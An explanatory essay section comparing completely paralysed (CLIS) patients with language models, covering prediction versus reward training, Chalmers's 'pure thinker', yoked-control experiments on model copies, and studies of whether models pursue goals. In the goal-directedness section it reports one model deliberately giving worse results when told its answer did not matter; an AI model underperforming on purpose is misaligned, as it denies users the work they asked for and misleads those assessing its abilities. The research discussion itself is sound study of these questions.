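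## Language models and the completely paralysed patient

Complete locked-in syndrome provides very little evidence about whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can think. Patients with the syndrome spent decades acting in the world before they were paralysed, and they still have needs, while a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. Cases of paralysis do undermine one general objection to the idea that machines can think, which is that nothing can think without moving.

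### Learning from prediction and learning from consequences

Developers begin by pretraining a model on a very large collection of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word in a passage. Training then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that really came next more likely. The error for each word is:

error = −ln p(next word)

If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.32, the error is 1.14. This is also the lowest free energy that the man in CLIS could reach when he heard light footsteps.

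The next word in the passage is the same whatever the model predicts, so pretraining resembles classical conditioning.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later and resembles operant learning. The model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) uses a version that takes answers in batches of eight and subtracts the average reward of the other seven from each answer's reward. If two answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the result for each rewarded answer is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and that answer becomes more likely. The result for each of the other six is 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29, and that answer becomes less likely.

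Developers also give models tools for running code or searching the web, and the model reads the results before it acts again. Reward training can cover many such steps, with the reward depending on how the whole task turns out, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* A 2026 model that works through a long software task in this way acts as well as predicts. "Predicts without acting" describes only a pretrained model that has not yet had reward training.

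### What a passive learner might miss

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that passive models lack something essential to genuine understanding, because they learn only from recorded data and cannot test their picture of the world by intervening in it. Living things must control the sensory consequences of their actions to stay alive, so they test theirs constantly.

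Suppose a man in LIS notices that his daughter tends to arrive soon after he looks at the door. He can find out whether his looking brings her by looking on some mornings and not on others. Someone watching a recording of those mornings can't choose when he looks, and the man may have looked only because he had heard her car.

Experiments with simpler learning programs support this argument. Schulz describes a study by Ostrovski and colleagues in which one program learned a task by trial and error, while a second program of the same design trained on the same data without acting. The second program failed to learn the task. A likely reason is that it never tried out its own mistaken choices, so nothing corrected them. But this is evidence about learning a skill, and people in CLIS learned their skills long before they were paralysed.

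Text also contains many reports of other people's experiments. A model that had read the man's diary could learn whether looking at the door worked, but it could not run the next test itself. *Predictive Minds* argues that this inability is the main thing keeping language models from fitting the theory of active inference, and lists reasons why the loop between acting and perceiving the effects might soon close. Tools have since closed much of that loop. For example, a model can now test a prediction by running a program it has just written and reading the error message.

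Pezzulo and colleagues could reply that the actions they have in mind keep an organism alive, whereas a model has no bodily needs that go unmet when its program crashes. That difference is real, but it implies that models lack needs rather than action, and a person in CLIS has needs but cannot act on them.

### Chalmers on thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that a thinker must have had senses at some time. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything, including its own body, and has no mental images.

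We can conceive of a machine with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Theories that make the body or action part of thought might supply such a reason, but only in their strong versions, on which all thinking involves the body. He argues that the evidence favours weak versions, on which only some thinking does.

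A pure thinker, a being that can think but has no senses, would have a narrow mental life. It could think about numbers, causes and itself, but it could not fully grasp what red or dancing is. It also could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. Language would help a great deal, because a being that could exchange text but had no other senses could learn about Obama from what people wrote, as most people do. It would still have only a second-hand idea of red.

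Someone who believes that thought depends on a living body will say that Chalmers has imagined only something that resembles thinking. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and replies that a machine that schminked would be on a par with a person who thinks. But this reply will convince only those who already agree that a body is not part of what makes something a thought.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a pure thinker is possible. It gives no reason to expect that training a program to predict text would produce one, and Chalmers says he is not arguing that language models think. He also believes that a human born without any functioning senses would very probably never develop the ability to think. This is close to Birbaumer's view of a person paralysed from birth, although Birbaumer is concerned with movement rather than the senses.

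The lack of senses is also becoming a weaker objection to language models. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers notes that some models train on images and others learn to control bodies, which gives them some sensory and bodily grounding. Surprisingly, though, the text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4, a model from 2023, had very similar scores on written exams.

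People in CLIS cannot settle whether pure thinkers are possible, because they still have senses and remember a lifetime of using them.

### Where the patient and the model differ

| Point of comparison | Person in CLIS | Model after pretraining only | Model that acts through tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past experience of acting | Decades | None, but many records of other people's actions | Attempts that earned rewards in training |
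| Effects of acting now | None that others can see | Only the text it produces | Changes to files and programs |
| What changes during use | The brain, through learning and disease | The text in front of it | The text in front of it and any notes it saves |
| Needs | Air, warmth, relief from pain, company | None known | None known, and its goals are in dispute |

By one definition, a person in CLIS still performs active inference and so is more than a passive predictor. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* counts any deliberate control over how much weight the brain gives a signal as active inference, and suggests that it may be impossible to eliminate all such control in someone who is still conscious. A man who listens for his daughter over the noise of the ventilator is exercising this control. Language models have a component called attention, but the shared name does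 not show that they deliberately control how they weight signals.

For the extinction hypothesis, the most important difference between the patient and a language model is that the patient's brain keeps learning, whereas developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it. In the simple rule for extinction, fixed weights amount to a learning rate of 0, so the model's expectations stay the same however many times it fails. A model left unused for five years will respond to a question just as it would have on the day of its release, because disuse doesn't change its weights.

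Something like extinction could still happen within a single task. If every tool fails, the record of failures becomes part of the text the model is reading and may make another attempt less likely. A new conversation removes the effect, unless the model has saved a note about the failures. Further training can also change the weights, so researchers can test what happens when rewards stop depending on what a model does.

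### Identical copies with and without control

Schulz made pairs of identical copies of a small language model and had them play a game in which they answered A or B twice. The original model had already learned to answer B and then A. One copy in each pair was rewarded mainly for this sequence. The other was yoked to it, like the control rats in the curare experiments, and received the same rewards whatever it answered.

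Each group of eight copies played 4,096 games. The copies with control gave the trained answer 4,039 times, and the yoked copies gave it 634 times. Punishment probably explains much of the change, because the game gave a small penalty for starting with B, and the yoked copies most often answered A twice, which avoided it. The result also resembles extinction, since the trained answer largely disappeared once rewards no longer depended on it.

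All the copies then learned a new task. In every pair, the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster, gaining an average of 4.0 percentage points more in expected reward. In a follow-up with other starting models, the yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no reward training, so the lack of control had done little harm. Schulz also ran 16 pairs in which both copies trained on the same prepared answers, so that only the link between answers and rewards differed. The copy with that link learned faster in all 16.

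If people in CLIS were like the yoked copies, they would still be able to learn after years without results, which would be good news for anyone offering them a BCI. But the experiment is a poor guide to patients, because the training lasted only 64 updates on a toy game and tested how fast the copies learned, not whether a goal survives. Schulz and Scheuber also stress that a machine that matches a theory of a human condition shows only that the process in the theory can produce the effect in that machine. Whether people work the same way still has to be tested in people.

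### Do language models have goals?

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability or may not be using it, and researchers face the same ambiguity when a patient fails with a BCI. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring the abilities separately:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

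In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking imprecise measurements of their heights. Suppose that random choices would give a 15-centimetre tower, the model measures well enough to reach 18, and it builds one of 17. Its score is 2/3, because it gained two of the three centimetres it could have gained over random choice. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks, though newer models have long since overtaken them. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

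One model gave worse results when told that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Birbaumer predicts something similar for people whose efforts achieve nothing, but the model was responding to an instruction rather than learning from failure. Its training text presumably includes many descriptions of people who stop trying when told that their work is pointless.

The same problem affects most attempts to find human conditions in machines. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text included a test that ruled out this kind of imitation. If somebody disabled a model's tools and the model wrote that it had lost hope, those words would be weak evidence that it had ever hoped for anything, because a human story might well continue that way.

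A model can also make consistent choices without working harder for what it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from one country or another. A ranking based on some of these choices predicted 94 per cent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of its ranking. A panel of other models judged the entries without seeing this promise.

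| What the researchers compared | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2 per cent |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | 76.8 per cent |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5 per cent |

The models could evidently write better when urged to, but promising a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. However, the experiment tested only promises. The models had never learned that good writing brings funding, so it does not show how they would behave if it did. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost. Still, their findings are a good reason not to treat consistent choices as proof of a goal, in models or in patients. K1's effort in spelling out the list of meals is much stronger evidence of a goal than simply saying yes to somebody's suggestion of curry would have been.

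Some researchers study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids of open squares and walls to a goal. The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games people write about.

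They also trained another program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, with roughly 70 per cent accuracy. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the reconstruction does not prove that the model relied on such a map, and changing the model's activity one layer at a time, at the points where the program had read the map, did not alter its moves.

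These results are fairly good evidence that the model could pursue a goal, but the goal came from the instructions. The experiment did not test whether the model would form a goal of its own, as the woman with the flickering lamp did when she chose a Father's Day present.

A test from animal research could show whether a model acts for the sake of an outcome. An experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food worthless to the rat, for instance by letting it eat its fill. A rat that was pressing to get food stops, while one that was pressing from habit keeps pressing. Schulz and Scheuber propose a version for language models that act through tools, but have not run it.

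### Inferences in both directions

Evidence that people in CLIS can think does not show that a language model that only predicts could think too. K1 and the woman with the lamp did more than predict, because they chose what to attend to and made deliberate efforts. They had also spent most of their lives acting on the world, and a mind's survival after the loss of movement does not show that a mind could develop without any movement.

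The opposite argument also fails. If researchers established that goals die out after five years in CLIS, their finding would be about brains that once had goals and went on learning from failure. A model with fixed weights cannot lose a goal in this way. Nor would the finding show that a pure predictor cannot think, since the hypothesis allows that patients who have lost their goals may still understand speech and remember their lives. The finding might be more relevant to a future model whose weights kept changing during use, but only to whether the model would keep any goals it had.

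The evidence from volunteers under curare supports the conclusion that a language model's lack of movement is not enough reason to deny that it thinks. A critic can still claim that a thinker must have moved at some point. Researchers could test this claim on a language model that had never controlled a body, but they would first have to agree on how to tell whether it was thinking.
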